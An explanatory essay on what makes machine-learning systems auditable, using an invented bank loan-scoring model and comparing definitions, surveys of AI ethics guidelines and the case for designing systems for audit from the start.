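# Auditability: Designing Machine-Learning Systems So That They Can Be Checked

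## What does it mean for a machine-learning system to be auditable?

A machine-learning system is auditable if an auditor can assess its data, model and design process from evidence. Auditability overlaps with transparency, which means that information about a system is available to a specified audience, but a system can have either property without the other. Banks, employers, hospitals and public authorities use machine-learning systems to make or prepare decisions about individuals, who can rarely tell from a single decision whether the system treated them correctly. An auditor can sometimes determine this, but needs a standard to assess the system against, and the organisation that runs the system must have kept the relevant evidence and be willing or obliged to hand it over.

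### A loan-scoring model

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a personal loan of 10,000 euros. The training data are the bank's records of 200,000 loans it made between 2016 and 2022. Each record lists what the bank knew when the customer applied (income, existing debts, years in the current job, postcode) and whether the customer repaid or defaulted. A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs, here the facts about an applicant, into an output, here the estimated probability that the applicant will default. *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) uses the notation y = f_θ(x), where x is the facts about the applicant, y is the output and θ is the parameters, the numbers that determine how much each fact counts.

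A training program sets the model's parameters. It repeatedly computes the model's estimates for past loans, uses a "loss function" to measure how far they are from the actual outcomes, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the gap. The bank keeps some loan records, the test data, out of training and uses them to check the model's performance. If the results are good enough, the bank stops adjusting the parameters and connects the model to its website. Besides the model, the deployed system includes the application form, the software that fetches the applicant's data, the rule that turns a score into a decision, and the loan officers who can overrule it.

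The rule comes from a profit target. The bank earns 800 euros in interest on a loan that a customer repays and loses 5,000 on an average default, so its expected profit at default probability p is 800(1 − p) − 5,000p, or 800 − 5,800p. Management wants an expected profit of at least 220 euros per loan, so the system refuses everyone whose estimated p is above 10 per cent, although the bank would break even at almost 14 per cent. The system records each application in a decision log, with the date, the inputs, the model version, the score, the decision and the name of any officer who changed it. The bank built the system and uses it, so it is both developer and deployer.

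An applicant with an estimated risk of 12 per cent is refused because of the target. An auditor who received only the model and its parameters would never find that reason. Much of the disagreement over what "auditable" means is about how much the auditor should be able to see beyond the model.

### What an audit is

An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against a stated standard, ending in a reported finding. In a financial audit, the familiar kind, an auditor checks the accounts drawn up by a company's directors against invoices, contracts and bank statements under published accounting rules. The auditor then reports whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to mislead a reader. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a self-assessment checklist from the European Commission's advisory High-Level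 Expert Group on AI, describes an audit in its glossary as an independent examination of required properties of an entity, which may be a company, a product or a piece of software.

The standard for an audit has to be set before the audit starts. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, refer to "predetermined criteria" and treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor might ask whether the evidence is strong enough to reject the hypothesis that the bank approves equally creditworthy men and women at the same rate. Without an outside standard, a firm can pass whatever the facts. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* cites the privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission imposes in settlements, which measure a firm against its own goals. Google submitted one suggesting perfect compliance for a period in which several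 courts ruled against its services.

The other precondition for an audit is evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) explains that ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work, requires practitioners to ask before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the necessary evidence. A company that has thrown away its invoices fails the second check and so is not auditable, however honest its directors are.

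Algorithmic auditing looks closer to financial auditing in the mid-19th century than to financial auditing today. England first required financial audits in that period, when there were no uniform auditing rules and no trained profession, and independent audits became an institution in the United States only with the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. The German Marshall Fund found no settled understanding of what an "algorithmic audit" is, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) still lists the lack of standard tools, metrics and documentation practices among the obstacles.

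### Four definitions

FAT/ML (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning) was a series of research workshops whose participants wanted algorithms to be publicly accountable. In *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, which came out of that circle, Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues ask developers to let interested third parties "probe, understand, and review" an algorithm's behaviour. The US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society of computer scientists, framed accountability as a duty to keep records. Its *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) says that models, algorithms, data and decisions "should be recorded so that they can be audited" when someone suspects harm.

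The High-Level Expert Group on AI defines auditability as a system's ability to undergo an assessment of its algorithms, data and design processes. The group used nearly the same words in its earlier guidelines, which the European Commission summarises under the title *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Toreini and colleagues, who approach the term as engineers, sort the technologies that can justify trust in machine learning into four classes (fairness, explainability, auditability and safety). Auditability technologies let third parties and regulators "supervise, challenge or monitor" a model's operation. Their later survey, *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2020), sets a stricter standard, that third parties can "verify the operations and outcome of a model".

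| Source | Who audits | What the auditor examines | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diakopoulos and colleagues (FAT/ML) | Any interested third party, or a designated one if information is sensitive | The algorithm's behaviour | Documentation, an interface for test queries, sample data, permissive terms of use |
| USACM | Unspecified | Models, algorithms, data, decisions | Recording |
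| High-Level Expert Group on AI | Internal and external auditors | Algorithms, data, design processes | Traceability and logging from the early design phase |
| Toreini and colleagues | Third parties and regulators | The model's operation and outcome | Technical methods, such as records of where data came from |

The FAT/ML principles are the least restrictive about who may audit. They hold that researchers should be free to run automated audits without breaching a company's terms of service, and that only sensitive information would justify confining the work to a designated body. The expert group also allows audits by a company's own staff, but wants independent audits to be possible where an application affects fundamental rights. The USACM principle does not specify an auditor, so a bank could satisfy it by keeping complete records and disclosing them only under a court order. ACM's successor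 text, *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022), partly fills this gap by calling for third-party testing in the public interest and for organisations to publish their auditing strategies. It accepts trade secrets as a reason to restrict access to qualified people, but never as a reason to limit outside scrutiny itself.

The definitions also differ in what they let an auditor examine. An outsider who can only query the system could submit two fictitious loan applications that differ only in postcode and compare the scores. An auditor with the records in USACM's definition could reopen the file of a customer whom the bank refused in March and recompute the score with the model version used at the time. Neither check would reveal why the bank chose postcode as an input. To learn that, the auditor would have to examine the design process,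 which only the expert group names in its definition, though it adds that information about business models need not always be open. In a case from Toreini and colleagues that involves both data and design, an auditor who finds bias in the training set needs a trail to establish whether it was already in the raw data or engineers introduced it when they cleaned and transformed the data.

### Whether recording is enough

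Most audits need records, but even a full archive can lack what the auditor needs. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines auditability from the auditor's side, as the ability to obtain accurate and relevant artefacts for answering concrete audit questions. "Who created this model?" is an easy question, but "Which measures against bias did the developer take during development?" is harder, and server logs will not answer it if nobody wrote the measures down. *AuditMAI* also advises against collecting everything, partly to protect privacy and partly because a mass of irrelevant traces makes a system more opaque.

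Zhao and colleagues also apply the test to the claim under audit. They study AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with software tools, but their reasoning applies to other machine-learning systems too. A claim is auditable when someone has specified, before any verdict, the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test because it specifies none of these.

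The bank's statement that "a loan officer reviews every refusal" is not specific enough to audit. An auditable version might be: "For every refusal between 1 and 31 March, an officer signed off before the letter went out, as version 3 of the review policy requires." An auditor could check this against the decision log, the staff login records and the mailing system's record. Suppose the mailing system shows 412 refusal letters but the decision log shows only 405 refusals. Every entry in the log may be true, but seven decisions are missing. Financial auditors distinguish between *occurrence* (the recorded events happened) and *completeness* (every event is on record). Protecting a log against tampering guarantees neither, because events may never have been logged and false entries can be protected too.

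Such gaps affect what the auditor may conclude. In a teaching case that Zhao and colleagues constructed, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. One email carries a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval. If that server's log is complete, this email contradicts the firm's claim. For another email, the firm has lost the relevant hour of the server's log, so the auditor gives a verdict of "undecidable" and names the missing record. USACM's definition does not allow for this third verdict, which is a reason to prefer the later definitions.

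### Transparency, explainability, traceability and accountability

People use all four words as near-synonyms of auditability. They come apart in cases.

Suppose the bank publishes its model, including the parameters, but keeps no decision log. Anyone can then calculate the score an applicant should receive, but no one can establish which scores the bank used last year, or how often officers overruled them and for whom. The system is transparent, but no one can audit its past decisions. Conversely, a bank that publishes nothing can make its system auditable by giving a supervisor full access under a duty of confidentiality. The German Marshall Fund describes audits as a possible substitute for transparency, since auditors investigate the system themselves and don't have to rely on what its owner chooses to disclose.

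A system is explainable if a person can be given understandable reasons for its output. If the bank replaced its model with a large neural network, its own engineers might be unable to say why one applicant scored 9 per cent and another 11. They could still check whether, among borrowers with an estimated risk of about 5 per cent, about 5 per cent defaulted, and whether that held for each age group. This check leaves out people whom the bank refused, since they never had a loan to repay, but it does not require understanding the network. Journalists at ProPublica did something comparable with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, and reported racial bias in it. Verma and colleagues, who cite that audit, hold that a system can be auditable whether or not it is inherently transparent or explainable, though both properties help. An explanation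 can also mislead an auditor. Baeza-Yates and Matthews warn of after-the-fact rationalisations that do not reflect how the system reached its decision.

Traceability is a narrower property, the ability to link an output to the data, model version and human decisions that produced it. The bank in the example can use its log to do this for any refusal. If the bank has no written lending policy, however, an auditor who traces a refusal has nothing to compare the decision with. Conversely, if the bank strips all customer identifiers from the log, nobody can use it to trace a particular customer's refusal, but an auditor can still use it to compare approval rates between groups.

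Auditability is hardest to separate from accountability, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI describes as being responsible for one's actions and their consequences, and being able to explain one's aims and reasons. Facebook (now Meta) commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018. The auditors were independent enough to publish, in July 2020, an 89-page report that called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, replied that the company would not make every change they called for, and nothing obliged it to. The German Marshall Fund, which recounts the case, concedes that the audit concerned company policy more than algorithms. The case still shows that outsiders can examine an organisation without being able to make it act on what they find.

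*Auditable Agents* (2026) treats accountability as a property that emerges only when a system does well enough on five dimensions: its actions can be recovered, the record covers their context, compliance can be decided, responsibility can be attributed and the evidence can be trusted. An accountable agent plausibly needs all five, but the Facebook case suggests that they are not enough, because even good evidence does not ensure that anyone faces consequences. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) more cautiously calls auditability "required, yet not sufficient" for responsible use. Even "required" may be too strong for legal accountability. USACM would hold institutions responsible for algorithmic decisions even if they cannot explain them in detail, and a bank does not escape liability for its refusals by losing its decision log.

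### Operational checks, periodic audits and the people who do them

An operational check is a test or review of a system in use. Each morning, the bank's software might compare the previous day's approval rate with the average of the past three months and alert staff when the two differ by more than five percentage points. That would catch a broken data feed within a day, but it could not show whether the usual rate was lawful. For that, the bank needs a periodic audit, in which someone checks a sample of decisions against the lending policy and discrimination law. USACM treats the two as separate principles, with auditability for cases of suspected harm and "validation and testing" as a routine duty.

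The border is becoming less sharp. Waltersdorfer and colleagues describe most AI audits as manual, laborious and one-off, and want to replace some of that work with continuous auditing, in which software collects the evidence and repeats the examination at regular intervals. They worked with a federal agency whose system extracts key facts from environmental permits. The agency's operators wanted to track the system's average confidence for each type of fact over time, while its legal analysts wanted to know whether a particular run had succeeded. Answering either question requires dynamic artefacts, which are traces from the live system, whereas answering a question about design decisions requires static documents, which seldom change. A periodic auditor can use both kinds, including the results of earlier operational checks, if someone kept them.

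Internal auditors belong to the organisation they audit. They can see every component and can intervene before deployment, when the system is still easy to change. But outsiders seldom see their results and have little reason to trust them, as Verma and colleagues report. Separating the auditors from the developers and users within the firm helps somewhat. US banking supervisors advise this in their guidance on model risk, so the engineers who built the invented bank's scoring model should not audit it.

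External auditors do not belong to the organisation they audit. The German Marshall Fund distinguishes second-party auditors, whom the organisation hires, from third-party auditors, who come entirely from outside. HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, hired auditors for a civil rights audit and advertised that its product had passed. Critics then questioned the auditors' independence and the scope of their work, and anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Verma and colleagues describe external bodies in the European Union that assess certain high-risk systems before they reach the market, so the German Marshall Fund paper is too sweeping when it says that external audits are necessarily retrospective. But an auditor who arrives after deployment depends on what the organisation recorded earlier. If the bank's log omits the model version, nobody can be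 certain which model scored a customer two years ago.

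## How do surveys of AI ethics principles treat auditability?

Since about 2016, companies, ministries, professional bodies and campaign groups have published more than a hundred statements of principles for ethical AI. The FAT/ML principles, the USACM statement and the expert group's guidelines are among them, and several research teams have surveyed these documents to find out which principles they share. In the best-known survey, transparency is the most common principle, but auditability has no category of its own. The share of documents that support auditability is about an eighth or almost nine-tenths, depending on how one counts.

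### How 84 documents became eleven principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether organisations around the world were converging on the same AI ethics principles. This text is a preprint, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version that September as *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). No database indexes AI guidelines, so the researchers searched in stages. They found 27 eligible documents through four web pages that collect links to such guidelines. They then searched Google for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", using a private browser window so that their search history would not affect the results. They found 13 new documents in the first 30 results for each phrase and another 15 in the results down to the 200th. They found 17 more through references in these documents and added 12 recent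 ones by 23 April 2019, for a total of 84.

Each document had to come from an institution, refer to AI or a related notion in its title or description, express a moral preference for some course of action, and be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. Private companies issued 19 of the 84 documents and government agencies 18. The preprint lists 20 documents from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, while the published version lists 21 and 13. African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations.

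One researcher then coded all the relevant text, attaching short labels, called codes, to passages to record what they were about. For example, a sentence asking banks to tell applicants why they were refused might get the code "explainability". The researcher worked without a fixed list of codes and produced 3,457, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped these into thirteen categories and merged two of them into others, which left eleven.

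Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents (87 per cent), more than any other principle. Justice and fairness appeared in 68, non-maleficence (the avoidance of harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The codes in the transparency category are transparency, explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and showing. Those in the responsibility category are responsibility, accountability, liability and acting with integrity. Neither "audit" nor "auditability" is a code in any of the eleven categories, in either the preprint or the published version.

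### Where audits do appear

Jobin and colleagues discuss audits in their text, as a means of putting three of the eleven principles into practice. Under transparency they cite ten documents for "audits and auditability". Data protection authorities wrote four of these: one each from Britain, France and Norway, and a joint declaration by French, Italian and EU authorities. The other six are

- the Toronto Declaration, by the campaign groups Access Now and Amnesty International
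- *Digital Decisions*, by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit
- a World Economic Forum white paper on discrimination
- the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, by the engineers' association IEEE
- the French government's Villani report
- the Council of Europe's charter on AI in the courts.

The published version has different reference numbers but cites the same ten documents.

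Under justice, the researchers cite four documents for auditing, three of which are already among the ten. Under non-maleficence, they cite eight others for a broader group of measures, "audits and assessments" by internal units, customers, users, independent third parties or government bodies. That makes 19 different documents. They cite two more, from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence and the UNI Global Union, in a separate passage on explanations that humans can audit.

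According to Jobin and colleagues, data protection offices and non-profits are the main advocates of audits for transparency, while suggestions for technical solutions come mostly from the private sector. The ten documents they cite on audits fit the first claim, since none is from a company. They cite six documents for the second claim. Three are from Telefónica, the software firm Sage and a technology trade association, and a fourth is from the Institute of Business Ethics. The other two are the Villani report, which they also cite on audits, and a document from a German government ethics commission. Three of the eight documents they cite on audits and assessments against harm are from Microsoft, Intel and a software industry association, so the companies in the sample were not opposed to checks as such. However, an "assessment" by a firm's own staff is a much weaker commitment than letting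 in a data protection authority.

At least ten of the 73 documents that call for transparency also call for audits, or about one in seven, but the true number is probably higher. The ten are citations supporting a sentence, not a count, and they leave out some obvious candidates. The FAT/ML principles, the USACM statement and the expert group's guidelines are all among the 84 documents, and all three ask for auditability in some form, but none is among the 19 that the researchers cite for audits. They cite the FAT/ML principles instead as a source for explanations in non-technical terms.

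### What issuers want disclosed, and why

Many of the documents call on developers and deployers to disclose more, but they differ widely on what should be disclosed. Jobin and colleagues list nine items. The limitations of a system have the most references (seven), followed by the use of data (four) and source code (three). Applicable laws and investments in AI have two each. The other four have one each: the fact that AI is in use, the evidence base for using it, who is responsible for it, and its possible impact.

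Source code and information about data use would let an auditor of the invented bank examine how it built its scoring model, and a statement of limitations might help her decide where to look for errors. But the list does not include records of past decisions, so an organisation could disclose all nine items and still leave no one able to audit what its system did in the past.

The issuers also give different reasons for transparency, which the researchers sort into four groups: reducing harm and improving AI (ten references), meeting legal needs (six), fostering trust (twelve), and supporting dialogue, participation and democracy (six). The researchers describe harm reduction as the primary reason but cite more documents for trust, so their references again seem to be a poor guide to how often documents give each reason.

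The four reasons call for different audiences. An auditor with confidential access to the bank's files could find harm, and a court could order disclosure for a lawsuit, without the public seeing anything. Democratic debate about automated lending would need public information. The audience for trust is less clear, because customers might trust the bank on an auditor's word or might want to see for themselves. Jobin and colleagues note that a minority of issuers worry that trust in AI may reduce scrutiny of those who produce it. *Digital Decisions* goes further than most in separating trust from understanding. It suggests ensuring that AI meets public expectations instead of demanding that people be able to understand it, which is close to asking for an audit of results.

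### Explicability

Transparency in this survey is a broad collection of related ideas. A smaller study had tried to give some of the same ideas a tighter structure. Cowls and Floridi, in *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, which dates from June 2018, compared five documents:

- the Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference that the Future of Life Institute organised
- the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI
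- the general principles in the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*
- a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission
- five principles from a House of Lords report on AI.

Cowls and Floridi counted 44 principles across the documents, leaving out five of Asilomar's 23 because those concern the practicalities of research. They found that most of the 44 fit under the four standard principles of bioethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (let people decide for themselves) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly). For the rest, they added a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility with accountability.

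Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, enlarged the study that November. They added the Tenets of the Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies, researchers and civil society groups, bringing the total to six documents and 47 principles. They also phrased the two halves of explicability as questions, "how does it work?" for intelligibility and "who is responsible for the way it works?" for accountability.

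Cowls and Floridi begin their case for a fifth principle, explicability, with a difference between AI and medicine. Bioethics assumes that one can tell the doctor from the patient. With AI, they argue, people may be in either position, and the positions are unequal because a small fraction of humanity designs systems that change the lives of almost everyone else. Often only the most expert observers, if anyone, can see and understand how those systems work. Explicability is meant to correct this, and they hold that the other four principles depend on it.

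They argue from each principle in turn. To make AI beneficial and harmless, people must be able to understand what good or harm it does to society. To preserve autonomy, people must know how a system would act in their place before they delegate a decision to it. Justice requires that someone answer for a serious bad outcome, and that requires some understanding of why it happened. At the invented bank, managers would have to know which applicants the model wrongly turns away. Loan officers would have to know how it treats, say, self-employed applicants before leaving such cases to it. A customer the bank wrongly refused would have to be able to find out who is responsible.

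This argument persuasively supports having information about a system, but its support for intelligibility in particular is weaker. The bank can compare predicted with actual defaults in each age group even if nobody understands the model. Understanding it matters more in the later steps, when someone has to predict how the model will behave in a new kind of case or work out what caused a particular error.

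The accountability half has a different gap. Suppose the bank tells a refused customer that her existing debts were decisive, and names the manager responsible for the model. This answers both questions, but she can't know whether the first answer is true unless someone compares it with the model and the decision log. Cowls and Floridi do not discuss such checks, and the word "audit" does not occur in their paper. They present their principles as guardrails and leave concrete recommendations to later work.

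The textual evidence for the principle is also slightly weaker than the authors claim. They write that all the documents refer to a need to understand AI decision-making and hold it to account. In support, they cite "transparency" in the Asilomar principles, "accountability" in the European Group's statement, both words in the IEEE's text and "intelligibility" in the Lords report, but neither paper cites a term from the Montréal Declaration.

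### From explicability to auditing

Floridi and colleagues then made 20 recommendations for Europe, several of which would make explicability something outsiders can check. The fourth is a framework that lets individuals obtain a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" of a decision, especially one with unwanted consequences. They expect industries to need different versions.

Recommendation 5 calls for legal procedures and better court technology so that judges can scrutinise algorithmic decisions. The procedures might include disclosure of sensitive commercial information, as in intellectual property cases. Where disclosure would be too dangerous, for instance to national security, the recommendation suggests technical substitutes such as zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that a later section explains.

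Recommendation 6 calls for auditing mechanisms that identify unwanted consequences such as unfair bias. It also proposes a "solidarity mechanism", perhaps with the insurance industry, for severe risks. Recommendation 7 covers redress for people harmed by AI. It proposes an "AI ombudsperson" to ensure the auditing of allegedly unfair uses, and a guided complaints process similar to a freedom-of-information request. At the bank, a refused applicant could then complain to someone with the power to have the system examined, which she could not do under explicability alone.

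The recommendation on auditing does not specify who should audit, what access they should have or which standard they should apply. The next two recommendations would fill some of these gaps. The eighth calls for agreed measures of trustworthiness, which would give audits a standard and could eventually serve as a basis for certification. The ninth proposes an EU oversight agency, comparable to the European Medicines Agency. It also proposes monitoring AI systems after release, as regulators already do with drugs, which would be a form of the operational check described in the previous section.

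The paper assumes that whatever redress mechanisms Europe adopts will rely on the framework for intelligibility in recommendation 4. This is questionable. Some complaints do depend on why a system made a particular decision, but an ombudsperson could look for bias in the bank's decision and repayment records without such a framework. Postponing audits until systems are intelligible would delay the ones that are easiest to do.

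### The same documents under other codes

How explicability is classified depends heavily on who does the sorting. Cowls and Floridi combine intelligibility and accountability in this one principle. Jobin and colleagues put "explicability" under transparency and "accountability" under responsibility. Their 84 documents include the paper by Floridi and colleagues, so their scheme splits that paper's fifth principle, explicability, between two categories.

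*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), another early survey, uses narrower categories. Its table of guidelines lists transparency or openness in 15 documents and explainability or interpretability in 10. The coding used by Jobin and colleagues would combine the two. A separate row for the certification of AI products, which is closer to auditing than either, has only four entries.

In their survey of trustworthy machine learning, Toreini and colleagues marked which published AI principles call for fairness, explainability, safety and auditability. They found calls for auditability in the Asilomar principles and in those of Google, Microsoft, Sage, Smart Dubai and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. Jobin and colleagues also reviewed all six texts but cite none of them for audits. They cite Sage and the trade association for preferring technical solutions instead.

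The two teams probably meant different things by "auditability". Toreini and colleagues use the word for a broad class of technologies, so they may count a general promise of accountability as covering it. A coder looking for the word "audit" would not count the same promise. The broad reading helps identify the technology that a principle might require, but it is weak evidence that Google or Sage had agreed to give auditors access.

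Two other surveys make auditing part of a named category. Fjeld and colleagues' *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, lists an evaluation and auditing requirement under accountability. Auditing fits better there than under transparency, since an audit examines conduct and can do so in confidence. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues' *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023) reviewed 200 guidelines and combined transparency, explainability and auditability in one category. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines this merged category to mean that AI should be transparent to all interested stakeholders, the information should be understandable to non-experts, and it should be open to audit "when necessary".

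A merged category makes support for auditability look much wider. A company that promises only to explain its decisions in plain language would count towards a principle with "auditability" in its name. The effect is easy to see if one applies the different approaches to the 84 documents of Jobin and colleagues:

| What counts as support for auditability | Documents | Share of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| A citation for "audits and auditability" under transparency | 10 | 12% |
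| A citation for audits under transparency, justice or non-maleficence | 19 | 23% |
| The same, plus the FAT/ML, USACM and expert-group texts and the two on explanations that humans can audit | 24 | 29% |
| The same, plus the six texts above that have a tick for auditability in the broad sense | 30 | 36% |
| Any transparency code, as in a merged category | 73 | 87% |

Every row covers the same documents. The third row gives the most defensible minimum, because it includes documents that plainly call for auditability and excludes those that may only promise openness. Even so, the non-maleficence references may include some documents that call for assessments but never mention audits. A reliable figure would require rereading all 84 documents with a fixed definition of auditability.

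Such a definition would have to account for inconsistent use of terms. The executive summary of the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) warns that people often use auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), evaluation and assurance interchangeably. If one issuer calls for an "independent evaluation" and another for an "audit", they may want the same thing, but a search for "audit" would find only the second. A firm may also call an internal review an audit even though the review has no stated standard and produces no reported finding.

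### A later count with the same categories

In *AI Ethics Guidelines*, Ienca and Vayena (2020) repeated the survey for the Council of Europe's committee on AI in February 2020. They found 116 documents, of which 101 mentioned transparency, again 87 per cent. They also covered documents in Spanish and Dutch, but excluded those from intergovernmental and supranational organisations. Documents from China, Russia and Mexico appeared for the first time, but there were still none from Africa or South America.

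The identical share is less impressive than it looks. The researchers' starting points included the earlier list of 84 and the list that Fjeld and colleagues had compiled, so the two samples overlap. They also kept the eleven categories and nearly all the codes. To compare regions, they added an automated search for words based on these codes, which counted a theme as present if it found a single match. None of the codes was "audit", so mentioning audits did not by itself count toward any theme.

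Ienca and Vayena's reading of the texts is more informative about audits than their counts. They distinguish transparency of algorithms from transparency of human practices, such as telling people how an organisation uses their data or forbidding conflicts of interest between AI companies and their overseers. For algorithms, they found that private companies tend to reduce transparency to technical methods for explaining a model's output, whereas national data protection bodies emphasise oversight methods such as audits. Their sample, which is larger than the earlier survey's but overlaps with it, supports the contrast in that survey. However, their discussion attributes the preference for technical solutions to "public actors", which contradicts their findings and may be a slip.

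They also found that most guidelines agree on transparency as a way to avoid problems, but leave open whether organisations should achieve it by publishing source code, the underlying databases or something else. An auditor could not test compliance with such a principle without knowing what the organisation had promised to disclose and to whom.

### What counting documents can and cannot show

The counts in these surveys are good evidence that an idea is in circulation. They establish that by 2019 companies, governments and non-profits were all using the vocabulary of transparency, and that several kinds of organisation had demanded audits. The counts are much weaker evidence that an idea is absent, as the three missing texts show.

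The documents are also not independent of one another. Jobin and colleagues count the AI Now Institute's reports for 2016, 2017 and 2018 separately, along with two versions of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. Their sample includes both the six documents that Floridi and colleagues synthesised and the synthesis itself, so a principle common to the six is counted again. Vayena is an author of both papers. The surveys also count a brief company blog post the same as a long parliamentary report, and a passing mention the same as a detailed proposal.

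Jobin and colleagues also acknowledge that such documents are hard to find systematically and that their sample probably leans towards English. Because the sample is not random, the 87 per cent figure applies to the documents they found and cannot be assumed to hold for all organisations that develop AI. They also stress that documents using the same word disagreed about what it meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to implement it.

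Both counts also cover only documents that predate a shift toward implementation. According to *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles*, a recent update of South Korea's principles, detailed guidelines for implementation followed the general principles after 2020, along with recommendations that companies adopt them in the workplace. These later documents probably contain more about audits than a one-page list of values does.

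Publishing a principle does not show that an organisation follows it. Ienca and Vayena warn that companies may promote self-regulation to avoid binding rules, and they reject voluntary guidelines as a substitute for law. *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance* (Nandi, 2025) starts from the count of 84 documents and treats audits as a way to close the gap between principle and practice. On this view, auditing is a way to find out whether an organisation keeps to principles such as fairness and privacy, so it does not compete with them for a place on the list. That is a reasonable defence of the decision by Jobin and colleagues to treat audits as a means. It also explains why the number of times auditability appears in lists of principles is a poor guide to its importance.

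## Why should a system be built for audit from the start?

The popularity of an idea among people who publish principles does not show that engineers should spend money on it. The argument for building auditability into a system has three premises:

1. Many harms from automated decisions show only across many decisions, or only inside the system.
2. The people who suffer these harms, and the authorities that police them, are outside the organisation that built the system.
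3. Much of the evidence they need disappears, or never exists, unless the designers provide for it.

If all three hold, and the harms are judged serious enough to justify the cost of producing the evidence, auditability is a design requirement. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) allow for differences in seriousness by distinguishing software that recommends songs from software that recommends critical medical treatment. A loan-scoring model is closer to the medical case.

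### Harms that no single decision reveals

In 1960 American Airlines launched SABRE, a computer system that travel agents later used to book flights on most airlines. Employees noticed that users tended to choose the first flight on the screen, so they picked sorting criteria that favoured American's own flights, as Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues recount in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014). The sorting rules were complex, so one odd result proved little, but over many results agents and rival airlines saw that the first flight was often an American one much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board required reservation systems to disclose their sorting criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

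A customer refused by the invented bank is worse placed than those travel agents because she sees only one decision. Suppose the bank approves 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 50 per cent of equally creditworthy applicants from another. An auditor would need records of about 390 applications from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and no customer has those records.

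Other harms are hard to find even with thousands of decisions to examine, because they result from choices made during development. When loan officers made decisions without automated systems, they interpreted the bank's policy case by case, and a supervisor could ask them why. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, argue that automation moves this ethical deliberation from individual cases to the design of the system. They add that most serious errors stem from flawed requirements, not coding errors. If they are right, an auditor who sees only outputs misses the stage where serious errors are most likely to arise.

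### Why the developer may not look

The second premise has exceptions. The bank loses the interest it would have earned from each reliable customer it wrongly refuses, so it has a reason to look for these errors, though much less reason to look for errors that cost it no money.

Sandvig and colleagues describe a case from 2010, when the economist Benjamin Edelman found what appeared to be hard-coded rules that put Google Health first in Google's results for health-related searches. Users might have been just as satisfied with that page as with a rival's, and Google gained from the arrangement. But it harmed competitors, who could not see the ranking code.

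Outsiders face barriers besides secrecy. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, add that most people lack the technical skill to understand an algorithm and that some models are too complex even for experts. People may not know that an algorithm is making decisions about them. The bank can overcome secrecy by giving an auditor access, and a trained auditor has the skill that most people lack. Even if the model is too complex to understand, the auditor can still compare predicted defaults with actual ones.

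### Auditing without the developer's help

The third premise is the most contestable, because outsiders have audited many systems without anyone's cooperation. They adapted a method that US government economists developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common version, researchers send employers equivalent CVs under names such as "Emily" and "Lakisha" and compare the replies. Sandvig and colleagues set out five ways to audit an online platform, some of them much closer to this method than others:

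| Design | What the researchers do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the platform's algorithm | Firms guard their code, and its behaviour depends on data |
| Non-invasive user audit | Ask users what the platform showed them, or collect their results | Causes are unclear, memories are unreliable and a representative sample is expensive |
| Scraping audit | Run a script that sends repeated queries | No random assignment, and a risk of breaking the law or the terms of service |
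| Sock puppet audit | Run programs that pose as users with chosen traits | Similar legal risks, and false data may disturb the platform |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruit people to act as testers | Cost, and false data if testers assume invented identities |

"Auditing Algorithms" (2014) considers the crowdsourced audit the most promising of the audit methods it compares. Under its reading of US computer-crime law at the time, hiring a person to behave like a program was legal, but running the program probably was not.

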